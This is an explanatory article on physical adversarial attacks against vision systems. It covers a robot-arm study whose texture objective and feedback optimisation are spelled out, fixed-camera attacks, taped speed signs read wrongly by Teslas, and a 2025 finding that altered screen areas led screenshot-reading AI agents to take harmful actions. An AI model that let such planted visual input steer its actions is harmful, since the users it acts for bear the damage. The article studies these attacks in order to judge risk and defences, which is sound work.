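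Other sensors help more with some objects than with others. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that a person is standing in the road even if a pattern on their shirt hides them from the camera. It is much less useful for reading the number on a speed-limit sign. The 2023 simulation study suggested cross-checking the camera against lidar but did not test it, and described it as an obstacle to attackers rather than a fundamental defence. Yan and Yin list attacks on lidar itself, lane detection, and the prediction of other vehicles' movements.

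### When an error determines the next view

A car that misses a stop sign still follows the road, so the attack has little influence on what the camera sees next. In the robot study by Lee and colleagues, the camera was on the robot's wrist, so a wrong movement also changed the next picture. The attack exploited this. Its main objective was to minimise

$$1-\cos\theta + 0.1\,d$$

where *θ* is the angle between the direction in which the gripper is about to point and the direction of the adversarial bottle, and *d* is the distance that would remain between them. Each successful step turns the camera towards the bottle and brings it closer, which keeps the pattern in view for the next step.

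The researchers included this feedback in the optimisation. They repeatedly let the simulated robot act for ten steps with the current texture in place, then used the views it had reached to improve the texture. EOT usually fixes the distribution of views in advance, but here the distribution changed along with the texture.

Drawing the robot towards the bottle was a more effective attack than simply disrupting its movements. A texture optimised only to make the robot's movements differ from normal stopped it from reaching its target in 15% of runs, compared with 82% for the texture that drew it to the bottle. With the first texture, the robot often recovered once the bottle was out of view.

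Averaging over frames would probably help little, because the errors all push in the same direction and each makes the next more likely. The attack also often worked without knowledge of the network controlling the robot. In simulation, a texture optimised for one network drew the gripper to the bottle in 57 to 71% of runs when a different network was in control. On the real robot, the attack still succeeded in 40 to 47% of trials when someone moved the object during the task, and in 37 to 43% when other things hid roughly half of it. However, the task was only to reach for an object. A robot that planned its route, checked what it had picked up or asked for confirmation would have more opportunities to detect the mistake.

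### Attacks without a change of view

If no pattern could fool a network from most views, that would lower the risk from fixed objects that moving cameras pass, such as road signs and parked cars. It would not affect attacks in which the view hardly changes.

A security camera above a door always sees visitors from roughly the same position, and a camera on a factory robot's stand may see the same table all day. Lee and colleagues note that flat patches have worked mainly against robots with fixed cameras. A moving camera can also have a stable view, as when a car follows a lorry at a constant speed and a pattern on the back of the lorry stays at nearly the same distance and angle.

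Someone who uploads a picture controls almost every pixel that the network receives. A content filter may shrink or compress the picture, but this changes it much less than driving past a sign changes the view of the sign, and an attacker who is blocked can try a new version. Attackers have a similar advantage against AI agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. In 2025 Lukas Aichberger and colleagues showed that altering small areas of a screen, such as part of a desktop background, could make such agents take harmful actions. The patterns had to work across different user requests and screen layouts, but no camera or lighting distorted them before they reached the network.

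The destruction rates from July 2017 are largely irrelevant to these systems, because even a faint perturbation that survives only mild resizing could be useful to an attacker.

### Whether simpler attacks matter more

Even when an optimised pattern works, an attacker may have an easier way to get the same result. Justin Gilmer and colleagues made this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, the 2018 paper that suggested putting a bag over the stop sign. They argued that researchers should first state what an attacker wants and can do, since real attackers rarely need a change to be imperceptible. For example, a convincing copy of a real 5 km/h sign would presumably have the same effect as the fake signs that fooled commercial cars, so the optimised signs help an attacker only if people do not take them for road signs.

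Evidence from real attacks mostly supports this view. In 2020 researchers at McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in two 2016 Teslas read the number as 85, and the cars began to accelerate under cruise control. In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found that the attackers had used simple tricks, such as altering a company's logo, and had not computed gradients.

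There seems to be no publicly confirmed crash caused by an optimised pattern. This is weak evidence of safety, because investigators might blame such a crash on an ordinary detection error, and few cars have so far driven themselves without a person ready to take over. In 2021 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned that stickers on a stop sign or paint on the road could mislead self-driving cars, and called for regular security checks of the cars' AI systems.

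One reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that human drivers also notice a covered or missing sign, so someone is likely to repair it soon. A pattern that leaves the sign readable to people could stay in place much longer and affect only automated cars. But this advantage depends on the pattern looking harmless, and the patterns that have hidden a sign from a detector throughout a car's approach have been conspicuous.

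Another reply is that these patterns are worth studying even if no criminal ever uses one. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial tests also measure how badly a system can fail, which ordinary testing may miss. On this view, a printed pattern that keeps a stop sign undetected up to the braking point is useful to engineers, because dirt, shadows or an unusual background might occasionally have the same effect.
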